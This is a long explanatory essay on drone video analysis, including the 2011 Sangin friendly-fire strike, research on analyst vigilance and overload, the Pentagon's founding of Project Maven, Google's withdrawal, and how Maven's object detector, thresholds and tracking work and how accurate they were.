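Fourteen months later, a different relay failed after Taliban fighters ambushed a Marine patrol on a heavily mined road in the Upper Sangin Valley on the morning of 6 April 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reconstructs what followed from interviews and a 381-page Pentagon report.

The patrol reported gunfire at 8:20, and a Predator was overhead seven minutes later. At 8:41 its pilot in Nevada saw muzzle flashes from three Americans lying in a poppy field and mistook them for insurgents. The patrol's lieutenant had told the Marines' base that his men were within 50 yards of the road, but some were more than 200 yards away.

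An Air National Guard analyst in Terre Haute, Indiana, was watching the same video. He typed that three friendlies were in view and shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. Almost at once he wrote that he couldn't tell who they were, but he stayed certain about the direction of the shots.

His messages went to a mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California, who thought the figures were firing east, towards the road. The trainee asked him to check again and did not tell the drone crew. The analyst couldn't hear the radio, so he didn't know a strike was imminent, and the pilot didn't know anyone disagreed with him. The Marines at the base authorised the strike at 8:49, while the argument in the chat continued. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic.

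When the pilot watched the recording afterwards, he saw that the flashes pointed away from the road and could not understand how he had seen the opposite. So the mistake was partly one of perception, unlike the Uruzgan crew's treatment of the children. The analyst had corrected it, but his correction reached no one beyond California.

Colonel Randy Newman, who led the investigation, put much of the blame on the lieutenant for losing track of his men. He also thought the analysts should have pressed their doubts harder. The analysts replied that they had learned in training not to step in when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime. The battalion in charge had recently changed its procedures to stop analysts' comments from delaying strikes.

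Speed was a concern for that battalion, since Marines under fire expect air support within ten minutes. But overload is a poor description of what went wrong, because the analyst had one short piece of video and read the important part of it correctly. He needed a way to tell the pilot, and perhaps another minute or two.

### How long can a person watch a screen?

Neither case shows that analysts usually notice what matters. Investigators can find an ignored warning in the chat log. But if an analyst fails to see a man burying a bomb, there is no message to find, and after the explosion it may not occur to anyone to check the video. Published investigations therefore probably overstate how common reporting failures are relative to missed detections.

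Experiments are a better guide to missed detections. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps. Twelve times each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they saw it. In the results he published in 1948, they missed about 16 percent of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, and the rate then rose only slightly, to about 28 percent. When volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the increase largely disappeared.

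The British experiments with closed-circuit television in prisons found a similar drop in the second hour.

Drone analysts watch for much longer than the two hours of Mackworth's test. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, later the head of Project Maven, described analysts spending 6 to 11 hours at a screen. Shanker and Richtel and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why America's drone warriors need a yellow Lab named Lily* both reported 12-hour shifts at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. Crew members can trade places, so they may not watch continuously for the whole shift.

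Most of the loss in Mackworth's test came early and then levelled off, so it doesn't follow that an analyst sees almost nothing by the eleventh hour, although tiredness would presumably add to the loss over a whole day. The early loss also means that shorter shifts would not help much, because most of a four-hour shift still comes after the first half-hour. Relief every 30 minutes might help, but it would take about twice as many people to keep one analyst watching each feed. Watching a live drone feed also differs from watching a dial, because it is more interesting, at least some of the time, and what counts as a signal is much less clear.

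Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had too little to do, some people at Langley had too much. Shanker and Richtel met a 25-year-old lieutenant who monitored ten overhead screens and as many as 30 chats, with a phone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other. At George Mason University, volunteers in a drone simulation watched one video feed, tracked the positions of other drones and followed instructions, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. As the number of drones and the pace of instructions rose, theta activity spiked sharply, which the researchers regard as a sign of extreme overload. Army researchers in Orlando found that soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right around them. Shanker and Richtel give no error rates for either experiment, so it's hard to say how much worse people did.

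"Overload" covers both problems, but they need different remedies. Software that monitors video of a quiet road and sends an alert when a truck appears could help a bored analyst. It might make things worse for the lieutenant with 30 chats, because the alerts would be one more thing to read.

Fatigue explains little about the Uruzgan strike. The screeners in Florida first reported a child just after seven in the evening, local time, and the primary screener was still reading the vehicles' route correctly an hour and a half later.

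### What could better detection have prevented?

The screeners and the crew did make detection errors in Uruzgan. They counted 21 men, two possible children and no women, but the vehicles carried more than 30 people. The crew also reported three rifles during the night, and the screeners agreed, but the passengers had none.

Seeing the women might have saved them. The crew and the air controller reasoned that teenagers can fight, but they had no similar argument about women, and the Kiowa crew stopped shooting once they saw signs of women. An object detector, a trained model that marks and names the objects in an image, might have spotted women where people did not. But it would have been limited by the same poor video, shot from about 14,000 feet and mostly in infrared until sunrise.

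A detector that reports every faint shape that might be a weapon would miss fewer real weapons but raise more false alarms. The crew was already looking for reasons to strike, so a few more false reports of rifles could have brought the attack forward.

When the crew saw no weapons, the pilot said that Afghans hid weapons under their clothes so that drones couldn't identify them. The crew could have explained away a detector's negative result in the same way, so even a perfect weapons detector might not have reassured them.

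Simple measurements could have helped more. If Benton's screen had shown the vehicles' distance from Khod in large digits, with an arrow showing that they were moving away, he would have had trouble believing they were approaching it. In Sangin, software that worked out the direction of the muzzle flashes could have supported the analyst, who disagreed with the pilot and the coordinator. A detector that only found people would have marked three figures in a field, which everyone could already see. The pilot needed the Marines' positions to know who the figures were, so a tracking device on each man would have helped more than better analysis of the video.

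Better detection would help most with failures that don't appear in the investigations, when a truck goes by while someone is bored, tired or looking at another screen. It could not have shown the captain in Uruzgan why a group of families was driving at night, or made the pilot pass on a screener's opinion that he didn't share. It also would not have removed the uncertainty expressed by the word "possible". Object detectors give each detection a confidence score, so if one had detected two children, the pilot would still have had to decide how much of the uncertainty to pass on.

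## Why did the Pentagon turn to machine learning in 2017?

Project Maven's first job was to deal with drone video overload, but that was probably not the main reason the Pentagon founded it. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who signed the founding memo in April 2017, wanted the whole American military to adopt artificial intelligence to stay ahead of China and Russia, and drone video was a good place to start. Video overload was still a real problem, which the Air Force had been trying to solve for at least seven years.

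### Hiring, television and triage

The simplest remedy was to hire more analysts, which the Air Force had done throughout the 2000s, but by 2017 the Pentagon no longer thought this possible. Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said at GEOINT, a yearly conference on geospatial intelligence, that adding 1,000 analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible" with the budgets of the day. A thousand people would have enlarged the Air Force's analysis network by less than a fifth, so he was ruling out even a modest increase, far smaller than the 100,000 analysts in the famous estimate.

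Existing analysts were also burning out from monotony broken by short bursts of intense concentration, so the Air Force cut their shifts from 14 hours to 10, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Intel Net*. Staffing a seat around the clock then took 40 percent more shifts, so some of any new staff would only have maintained existing coverage.

In 2010 the Air Force tried using techniques from television to handle its drone video. Infowarrior's *Military Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*, a repost of a New York Times article, describes the military studying how broadcasters share highlight clips and testing the telestrator, which sports commentators use to draw on the picture. An analyst could use one to show troops where a danger was. The telestrator was less useful for the archive because, as RAND pointed out, freehand drawings are hard to search or standardise.

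RAND's researchers visited the control room of a reality television show that films around the clock for weeks and displays all its feeds on one wall. Staff called story producers type notes as events happen, and the software attaches the notes to the matching clips so that an editor can later search by keyword for every argument in the kitchen. The television professionals could hardly believe that the Air Force didn't already work this way. RAND recommended a similar wall and database for the Air Force, plus headsets that would turn an analyst's speech into chat messages.

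These ideas were sensible, but someone still had to watch the video. A story producer usually watches four screens at once, which is acceptable because missing something puts no one's life at risk and he can fix his notes later. He also knows everyone on camera and roughly what the producers have planned for the day. A drone analyst has to work out who the people are and what they are doing before he can write a useful label, so labelling the archive properly would have taken about as much attention as analysing it.

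RAND's most ambitious proposal was to assign crews to areas instead of individual aircraft. An area crew would handle everything urgent over, say, Baghdad, and grow or shrink with the day's events. In RAND's example, the crew for one district of the city starts the day with five people, only one of whom watches video. A second analyst joins at 4 a.m., when another drone begins tracking movement along the river. A third joins for an hour at 6 a.m., in case someone ambushes the troops setting up a patrol base. The remaining analysts would form a pool, doing less urgent work and joining the area crews when they get busy.

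The supervisor of the area crew would perform the "PED triage" and leave the less urgent video to the pool. But he would have to choose before anyone had looked closely. Video of a quiet street is safe to set aside only if the street stays quiet, and somebody has to notice when it doesn't. The pool would also lose people to the area crews on the busiest days, so deferred video would probably pile up fastest when it was most likely to matter.

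RAND expected software to fill this gap eventually, but in 2012 it judged that the software was not ready and that nobody yet knew how fast or accurate it needed to be. The Air Force did not start to abandon its one-crew-per-aircraft model until 2019.

### Software that looked for verbs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, had been paying for video-analysis software since before 2010. Its VIRAT programme was meant to develop software that could find particular activities in aerial footage. A more ambitious programme, Mind's Eye, began around 2011. Its research teams tried to build software that could recognise 48 actions, including carrying, chasing, digging and burying, and describe the scene in words.

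Analysts ultimately need to know what people are doing, such as whether a man with a shovel is burying something. But actions (verbs) are much harder for software to recognise than objects (nouns). The software has to find the man and the shovel, follow both through many frames and then decide what the movement amounts to. Mind's Eye was also meant for cameras on small ground robots, and its researchers worked largely with ground-level clips of people acting out the verbs. Even a system that did well on those clips might have failed on drone video, in which a person is a small shape seen from above.

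In January 2017, the Air Force was still asking for something that worked. Colonel Kristofer Gifford, an intelligence officer at its headquarters, told an industry lunch that the number of sensors kept growing while analysts' capacity to keep up was "flat-lining", according to C4ISRNET, a trade publication. He compared the analysts' work to watching every football game on a Sunday from start to finish, which he said hardly anyone does. He wanted software that worked like NFL RedZone, a television channel that shows every score from every game as it happens. For less urgent missions, the software might give an analyst a report every three days on what had probably been important at a certain place.

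Gifford's comparison is good, perhaps better than he intended, because it also shows why the task is hard. RedZone viewers can skip the dull parts because the channel's staff follow all the games for them, and the staff know what to look for because the field has a goal line. Software that did this for drone video would need some equivalent of the goal line, which a village road lacks.

The Air Force's analysis network ran on closed systems, each built for one purpose. Gifford thought the biggest immediate challenge was replacing these systems with an open design while keeping them running. Until engineers did that, even an excellent algorithm would have been hard to add to the network.

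### What deep learning changed

Before 2012, engineers who wanted software to recognise a truck usually chose by hand which visual features it should measure, such as edges, corners and textures, and then trained a fairly simple program to sort images by those measurements. In deep learning, a network with many layers of adjustable numbers learns the features as well as the sorting. Engineers show it labelled pictures, compare its answers with the labels and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the error.

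Neural networks were decades old, but large collections of labelled photographs and fast graphics chips made them practical. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a deep network in the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was missing from their network's top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the winning error rate had fallen below 4 percent. Other researchers adapted such networks to find several objects in one image and draw a box around each, quickly enough to keep up with video.

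By the time Work's staff were looking for a project, anyone could watch a convincing demonstration. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, describes one that the team used in a presentation. As James Bond rode a motorbike through a market, labels popped up on screen for the motorbike, the vehicles and even a basket.

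To find trucks in video with deep learning, the Pentagon needed thousands of pictures in which a person had already marked the trucks, rather than experts to describe a truck mathematically. The military had an enormous store of video but, as earlier efforts to search it had shown, almost no labels for what was in it.

The software was also still unreliable. Breaking Defense presented Maven's launch as progress, but recalled a favourite example of Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director under President Obama. It was a photograph of a baby holding a toothbrush, which a program had captioned as a young boy with a baseball bat. She said that when such systems are wrong, they are wrong in ways no human would ever be. An analyst would therefore have trouble guessing where the software was likely to fail.

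### The memo of 26 April 2017

Work, a former Marine artillery officer, had become deputy secretary under Obama in 2014 and agreed to stay on for the first months of the Trump administration. The White House had already named his successor when he signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The memo is less than two pages long, and its deadlines reflect how little time he had left.

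Work opened by writing that the Pentagon had to use artificial intelligence and machine learning more effectively to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He wrote that it had taken only tentative steps so far and needed to move much faster. He gave the new team the objective of turning the Pentagon's enormous volume of data, of any kind, into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed".

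Drone video comes up only in the third paragraph, as the team's first task. Work told the team to support the campaign against ISIS by fielding technology that would "augment or automate" the PED of drone video. This video came from tactical drones, the smaller ones flown for ground units, and from medium-altitude aircraft such as the Predator and Reaper. He expected the technology to reduce the analysts' workload, produce more usable intelligence and improve military decisions.

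The team had three jobs. First, it had to organise the labelling of data and obtain or adapt algorithms. The data needed labelling because the existing models had been built for civilian images. Manson told Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the early ones could pick out the tiers of a wedding cake or a bridal veil. Second, the team had to work out how much computing power the algorithms needed and how to get it to the field. Third, it had to build the results into the military's established systems in "90-day sprints", a term borrowed from software companies, whereas major updates to the Air Force's analysis network had been taking up to seven years.

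Work had the team report directly to him every month, with the first update due by 1 May, five days after he signed the memo. The under secretary of defense for intelligence would oversee the team, with a steering group of senior officials from the services, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's legal office. Work assigned the job of team director to the director for defense intelligence (warfighter support), a post Shanahan already held. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran the project from day to day as its chief.

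The team's first product would draw boxes around trucks in video, but Work's memo also gave the team a much larger remit. Once the first sprints had succeeded, it was to bring similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence. Work also told it to consolidate existing projects in that field that developed or used artificial intelligence, machine learning or automation.

Work gave no figure for how much video went unwatched, and he set no target for the software's accuracy or for the hours it would save analysts. He also did not mention mistaken strikes.

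In June 2017 Cukor explained the plan to an industry audience, C4ISRNET reported. The software would first detect objects, name them and alert an analyst to the ones he cared about, such as the white pickup trucks that everyone was then chasing around Mosul. Later sprints would aim to recognize activities, such as three people digging a hole in the middle of nowhere, which Cukor said would mean they were planting a bomb. The eventual goal was to find everyone digging a hole in an entire city without going through thousands of hours of footage.

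This was also the ambition of Mind's Eye, and it goes well beyond sorting. People also dig holes for wells, graves and drains. Software that labels all of them as bomb-planters would make the same kind of unjustified inference as the Predator crew in Uruzgan, who took men stopping to pray as a sign that they were Taliban. Cukor hoped that commercial researchers would achieve a "massive breakthrough" in activity recognition by the autumn, which suggests he knew the technology wasn't ready yet.

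Cukor planned to begin with small tactical drones because they had the fewest analysts. This suggests that he mainly wanted to get information from video that hardly anyone was analysing. If his main purpose had been to relieve exhausted crews, he would presumably have begun with the Predator and Reaper feeds they were watching. Experimenting may also have been easier where fewer people had established habits.

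### Was overload the reason or the first application?

There is a decent case that the Pentagon turned to machine learning because of video overload. Generals had been asking for computer filters since 2010. Early in 2017 Shanahan said that, for the first time he could remember, the shortage of processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) was worse than the shortage of aircraft. *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* (Pellerin, 2017), an official article, presents the first task as helping analysts encumbered by the volume of video. Outside the Pentagon, Justin Bronk, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told RUSI that drone data had long outstripped what organisations relying on human analysts could process.

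If the problem was long-standing, it does not explain why the Pentagon acted in 2017. The amount of video also doesn't seem to have jumped. Air & Space Magazine reports that the Air Force archived about 402,000 hours of video a year in the middle of the decade. That equals about 46 cameras recording non-stop, compared with the roughly 42 suggested by the Air Force's flying hours in 2012. The two figures may not cover quite the same aircraft, but they don't seem to show a sudden increase.

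By 2017, deep learning had made the old request for a filter realistic, and Work, the official in charge, had made artificial intelligence his priority. According to Breaking Defense, artificial intelligence was the centrepiece of the Third Offset Strategy, a plan largely of Work's making to regain the technological lead over Russia and China. The name refers to two earlier periods when the United States offset larger enemy forces with better technology, first with nuclear weapons and then with precision weapons and stealth.

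In the interview with Jon Bateman, Manson says that the Pentagon started looking for "some kind of AI project" in 2016, the year before the memo. Its greatest worry was a war with China, and Work wanted automation fast enough to get ahead of an enemy's thinking. Cukor then proposed computer vision as a project that could demonstrate the future of war. In this version, the Pentagon chose the technology before it chose the problem. Bateman, who was then working for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and received a briefing from the Maven team, remembers it similarly. He says people felt great urgency about artificial intelligence but often didn't know where to begin, and video was something tangible that suited the software of the day.

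Work's own aims went further. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recounts that Work told her artificial intelligence had always been about the pursuit of autonomy. He distinguished "autonomy at rest", software that finds targets and matches them with weapons, from "autonomy on the move", robots that would cross the front line first. A program that flags pickup trucks for an analyst is a modest first step towards autonomy at rest.

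Cukor had more personal reasons. In Afghanistan, where roadside bombs were the main cause of death among American troops, he couldn't reliably find out from paper records and outdated programs where bombs had gone off before. He and a young Marine once carried a computer server into Kandahar by helicopter, where it took up a passenger's seat, but it was useful mainly for heating a room whose windows had been blown in. He concluded that the United States had very sophisticated weapons but primitive ways of deciding where to aim them.

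*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, adds that Cukor wanted to reduce the mistakes in which American forces killed civilians, allies and their own troops. So at least one founder connected Maven with disasters like Uruzgan and Sangin, although Work left them out of the memo. Cukor also wanted defence spending to tie the young American AI industry to the United States before its companies sought customers in China. In a draft paper from 2017, he wrote that government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments.

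Manson's most serious claim is that sorting drone footage was only the "ostensible" aim, and that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use artificial intelligence to target people and objects. Most of her evidence comes from interviews she conducted years later, after Maven had become a targeting system. People who have built something influential tend to remember having planned it, and Cukor had reason to present himself as far-sighted. Still, some of his public statements in 2017 fit her account. He compared the arrival of machine learning in the Pentagon to that of nuclear weapons, and he predicted that machines alone might make the first moves in a future battle. His example of an alert was a truck that American forces were chasing.

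The Pentagon also may not have hidden a separate purpose behind the video project. Video analysis had supported targeting since the first armed Predators, so a tool that helped analysts find trucks would also help someone strike them, whatever its founders intended. The dispute is about whether officials were candid when they described Maven as a way to save analysts' time.

The China motive deserves some suspicion too. Manson thinks officials partly invented the fear of Chinese military AI to justify the American effort, because American military documents discuss the subject before Chinese ones do. Officials who want money for a new technology also have a strong incentive to mention a rival who might get it first. But Work had built a strategy around Russia and China before Maven existed, so it is hard to believe that he raised the threat only to justify the project.

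Video overload best explains why Maven began with video and why the services could see a use for it. Competition with China and Russia better explains why Deputy Secretary Work took charge himself and gave the team 90 days at a time. If nobody in the Pentagon had worried about China, the Air Force would probably still have bought software to filter its video, but slowly, as one more upgrade to its analysis network. If the video problem had already been solved, Work would probably have founded much the same team in spring 2017 and given it a different first task, perhaps satellite images or captured documents.

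How to judge Maven depends on its purpose. If it was meant to relieve analysts, it succeeded if they missed less or could spend their time on harder problems, but if it was meant to spread artificial intelligence through the military, it could be called a success once many units used it, even if nobody had measured whether the analysts' work improved. Cukor seems to have cared more about spreading the technology. According to Manson, he pushed the military to use barely tested systems in real wars because he thought the software, and the troops' skill with it, could improve only through such use.

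### Google joins and leaves

Cukor wanted the best commercial software, which to him meant Google. He first approached DeepMind, Google's London research laboratory, and got no response. He then tried Google Brain, its American counterpart, also without success. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, was looking for customers and took the work.

Manson tells Hendrix that Cukor hoped Google would produce computer vision algorithms to find and classify objects in drone video. Cukor also hoped the company would build what he imagined as a Google Earth for war, a digital map on which an operator could click a dot to get the coordinates and other intelligence about that spot. Google described its part more modestly, saying that it was supplying open-source machine learning tools, that the software flagged images for a person to review and that the uses were non-offensive.

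Many employees learned about the contract only in early 2018, and in April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They wrote that Google should not be "in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. Executives had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also argued that Google could not hand its moral responsibility to a customer, and that the work would damage users' trust and the company's ability to recruit.

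Pentagon officials publicly answered that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Work, who had left office by then, instead accepted that the software might contribute to someone's death. But he said it might also save hundreds of Americans, allies or civilians from an attack, and that the employees were not considering those people.

Work's reply is the better one because it addresses the objection. The signatories had predicted how the military would use the technology, and the official denial rested only on the officials' word. The employees' prediction turned out to be right. Manson calls their worries "well-founded" and reports that the team was already trying to put algorithms on drones, and perhaps missiles, at the beginning. That doesn't settle whether a company should refuse such work, since someone who believes that better video analysis prevents mistaken strikes could accept the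 prediction and still think Google should have stayed.

Several engineers resigned, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. Cukor had lost the company he had counted on to build his map, and turned to Palantir, a data analysis firm he had known since about 2009.

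Google eventually returned to military work after the protest, and in 2025 it dropped its restriction on weapons. Manson notes that several technology companies have reached a compromise with their staff by keeping government projects in one part of the business, so employees who object can work elsewhere. By April 2026 the Pentagon was considering Google, OpenAI and xAI to replace Anthropic's language model Claude in Maven. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens, a much narrower demand than the one Google's employees had made eight years earlier.

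## How does the video filter work, and how accurate has it been?

Maven's video filter is an object detector that draws a box around each object it recognises. People see only the boxes whose confidence score is above a chosen threshold. When the Maven team first sent the filter to troops at war in December 2017, some found it so useless that they disconnected it. It got better, but the public record doesn't show by how much. The published accuracy figures range from below 30 percent to about 80 percent, but they measure different things, and none shows how much the filter missed in use.

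### From a list of objects to a box on the screen

The first version was simple. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) recounts that a colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. This impressed Deputy Secretary Work, who then approved the project.

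The team began by choosing which kinds of object the filter had to recognise on real missions. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor told a technology conference in 2017 that the immediate focus was on 38 classes of object, mostly things that mattered in the fight against ISIS. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's budget document *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives person, vehicle and weapon as examples.

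The list also limits what the filter can report. A detector with no class for motorbikes will either ignore a motorbike or label it as something else. One with a single class for "person" could have counted the passengers in Uruzgan, but it couldn't have helped the crew decide whether some of them were children.

Next, people had to label examples of each class by hand. Military analysts and engineers cleaned up the video and labelled it using a data-labelling company's services on classified and unclassified networks. Allen (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that they had labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets and that the team hoped to reach 1 million by the end of January 2018.

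At 30 frames a second, 150,000 frames make up only 83 minutes of video. Labellers would have quickly learned that consecutive frames are almost identical. Training a model on a thousand such images of the same truck adds little, so it is better to take occasional frames from many flights. An even split across 38 classes would give about 4,000 images per class, but the real split was probably very uneven, since the archive must have held far more footage of pickup trucks than of rocket launchers.

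Labelling also requires judgment. If a man is carrying something long and thin, the labeller has to decide whether it is a rifle or a shovel, and the training process treats the answer as correct. If labellers call every doubtful object a weapon, the model will learn to do the same.

Engineers then trained a neural network on the labelled frames until its boxes roughly matched the ones people had drawn. For a fair test, they have to use frames the model has not seen, taken from different flights and preferably over different places. Frames from the same flights are largely near-copies of the training frames, so testing on them makes the score too high.

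Cukor described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a much larger container of software and hardware. The code can be this short because nearly all the information the algorithm uses to tell a truck from a boulder is stored in numbers set during training.

In the first deployment, the model ran on the ground computers that received the video, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). It treated each frame as a separate still picture and produced a list of boxes, each with a class and a score, such as "vehicle, 0.85". The score is not a true probability, so engineers would have to check many boxes with this label and score to learn what share really contain vehicles, and that share can change when the drone moves to another region.

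Treating each frame separately makes the boxes flicker. At 30 frames per second, a detector that finds a truck in 80 percent of frames will miss it about six times a second. Tracking software reduces the flicker by linking the boxes from one frame to the next. Public descriptions of Maven mention tracking but don't explain the method.

1. The software corrects for the movement of the camera.
2. It predicts from a truck's recent movement where its box should be in the next frame.
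3. It compares the predicted box with each new one, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover.
4. If the result is high enough, it treats both boxes as the same truck.
5. If nothing matches, it keeps the track going for a few frames in case the truck reappears, and then drops it.

Tracking can also remove some false alarms, which are alerts where no object of interest is present. At 30 frames a second, one false box in every 1,000 frames means one every 33 seconds. Software that ignores any box lasting less than half a second will remove most random flashes, but not a rock that looks like a building in every frame.

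Finally, the software compares each score with the alert threshold and shows the boxes that pass. Manson told Hendrix that the team had to choose between marking objects with a box, which leaves the object visible, and a blob, which could cover a weapon on a man's shoulder. The team also connected the detector to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that works out an object's coordinates and puts it on a map. Analysts had previously done this by hand.

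### What a threshold costs

Suppose a drone records 10,000 one-minute clips, nearly a week of continuous video, and 50 of them contain an object of interest. The filter's recall is the share of those 50 clips that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of the other 9,950 that it flags by mistake. The table uses invented rates to compare two thresholds for the same filter.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
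|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Real clips shown | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms shown | 199 | about 50 |
| Total clips analysts see | 239 | about 80 |
| Real clips nobody sees | 10 | 20 |

With the looser threshold, analysts watch four hours of video instead of a week's worth. Although the filter flags only 2 percent of empty clips, five out of six alerts are false because there are 199 empty clips for every one that contains an object of interest. If only 5 clips in the week contained such an object, about 98 percent of the alerts would be false. The same filter can therefore seem much more accurate over a busy city than over an empty road.

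The stricter threshold cuts the analysts' viewing time to 80 minutes, and three in eight of its alerts are real, but it doubles the number of misses. Which threshold is better depends on how serious a miss is, and misses are usually much more serious on a live feed than in the archive.

Cukor said his goal was for one analyst to eventually do two or three times as much work. This is modest compared with the example, in which the filter removes more than 97 percent of the video. To double an analyst's output, the filter would only have to remove half the clips, and with a threshold that loose it would probably miss very little. But the analyst would face thousands of false alarms a week, and people soon stop looking at alerts that are nearly always false.

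Misses are much harder to notice than false alarms. With the looser threshold, the 10 missed clips are among 9,761 that no one has watched. A supervisor who picks 500 of those at random and spends more than eight hours watching them will find, on average, about 0.5 misses. He has a 59 percent chance of finding none, and he might then conclude that the filter is working perfectly. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, he would have to watch about 2,500 clips, or 42 hours of video.

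It would take less work to run the filter on footage that people have already searched thoroughly and count what it misses. That works only if the old footage resembles the new footage and the people found everything in it.

A single accuracy figure can also be misleading. In the example, the looser filter classifies 97.9 percent of the clips correctly. A program that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would classify 9,950 of the 10,000 clips correctly, or 99.5 percent.

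### Why a drone's view is difficult for software

Allen explains that Maven needed so many labelled images because drone footage varies in altitude, angle, resolution and the number of objects in view. A model trained only on images of trucks from one height may not recognise them from another.

The most basic difficulty is probably that objects look small in the video. If the operator zooms out until a picture 1,280 pixels wide covers 200 metres of ground, a five-metre pickup is 32 pixels long and a man's shoulders are about three pixels across. The camera doesn't record enough detail at that scale to show a rifle, and no amount of training can make up for that. Even in ordinary photographs, detectors did much worse on small objects. RetinaNet, a leading detector that Facebook researchers published in 2017, scored about 50 out of 100 on large objects in a standard test and about 22 on small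 ones, those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but small objects are still harder to detect.

The angle makes people hard to recognise too. Most photographs show people from eye level, with a face, arms and legs, but from above a person may appear as a head, shoulders and a long shadow. Manson told NPR, in an interview on Texas Public Radio's website, that Maven's early models mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, which are understandable mistakes from that height. They also identified a cloud as a school bus. That mistake seems to come from the models' training on civilian pictures, since the Pentagon presumably wasn't looking for school buses in the fight against ISIS.

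At night drones film in infrared, which records heat instead of colour. A truck with a warm engine stands out, but one parked for hours may be as warm as the ground and almost disappear. The white pickup trucks that Cukor wanted to find don't look white in infrared. A model trained only on daytime video has to relearn much of the task.

New terrain can be as hard for the software as a new camera. Shanahan, Maven's director, told Government Executive that the software was "flying against a different environment than it was trained on". The new environment might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that hadn't appeared in the training video. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks, according to Bateman and Manson. American officers called the technology companies to demand better algorithms and had the models retrained overnight on pictures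 of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

Retraining works, at least when there are plenty of new images and the enemy's vehicles are lined up on a road. But someone has to notice that the model is failing before anyone can fix it. This is easy when the model labels objects in the sky as school buses, but hard when it stops detecting objects that are there.

Manson also warns of "algorithmic drift", the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time. The numbers in a finished model don't change unless engineers change them, so the cause must be changes in what the drones film, such as leaves falling, roads flooding, or fighters switching from pickups to motorbikes.

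Enemies can deliberately make the task harder. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things that hinder Maven. Allen mentions subtler attacks, such as changing an image in ways that a person can't see but that reliably fool a detector, or slipping false examples into the training data. An army in the field would probably find it easier to use decoys such as wooden tanks.

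### The first deployment

Maven's first algorithms reached a war zone in December 2017, less than eight months after Work's memo, and analysed video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Government Executive reported that month that the algorithms were helping intelligence analysts from Special Operations Command at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 percent.

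Shanahan called the speed of these updates perhaps one of the team's most impressive achievements. Analysts corrected the wrong labels they saw, and the corrections helped improve the model. This was a sensible way to adapt the software to a new place, but some of the improvement may have been specific to the few scenes the drone was filming that week. If the team measured the 80 percent on the same kind of footage it had just used for the updates, the software might well have done worse a hundred miles away.

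Reporters disagree about where this happened. Manson places the first use at Baledogle, an airfield in Somalia where American special forces were based. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven reached both Somalia and the war in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, so there may have been two deployments at almost the same time. Accounts of the training data also differ. Shabibi writes that the models first learned from thousands of hours of Somali footage, while Government Executive reports that they learned from thousands of hours of footage from the Middle East and were then deployed to a region that looked different. The scrub, animals and scarce buildings that Shanahan described would fit Somalia at least as well as Iraq.

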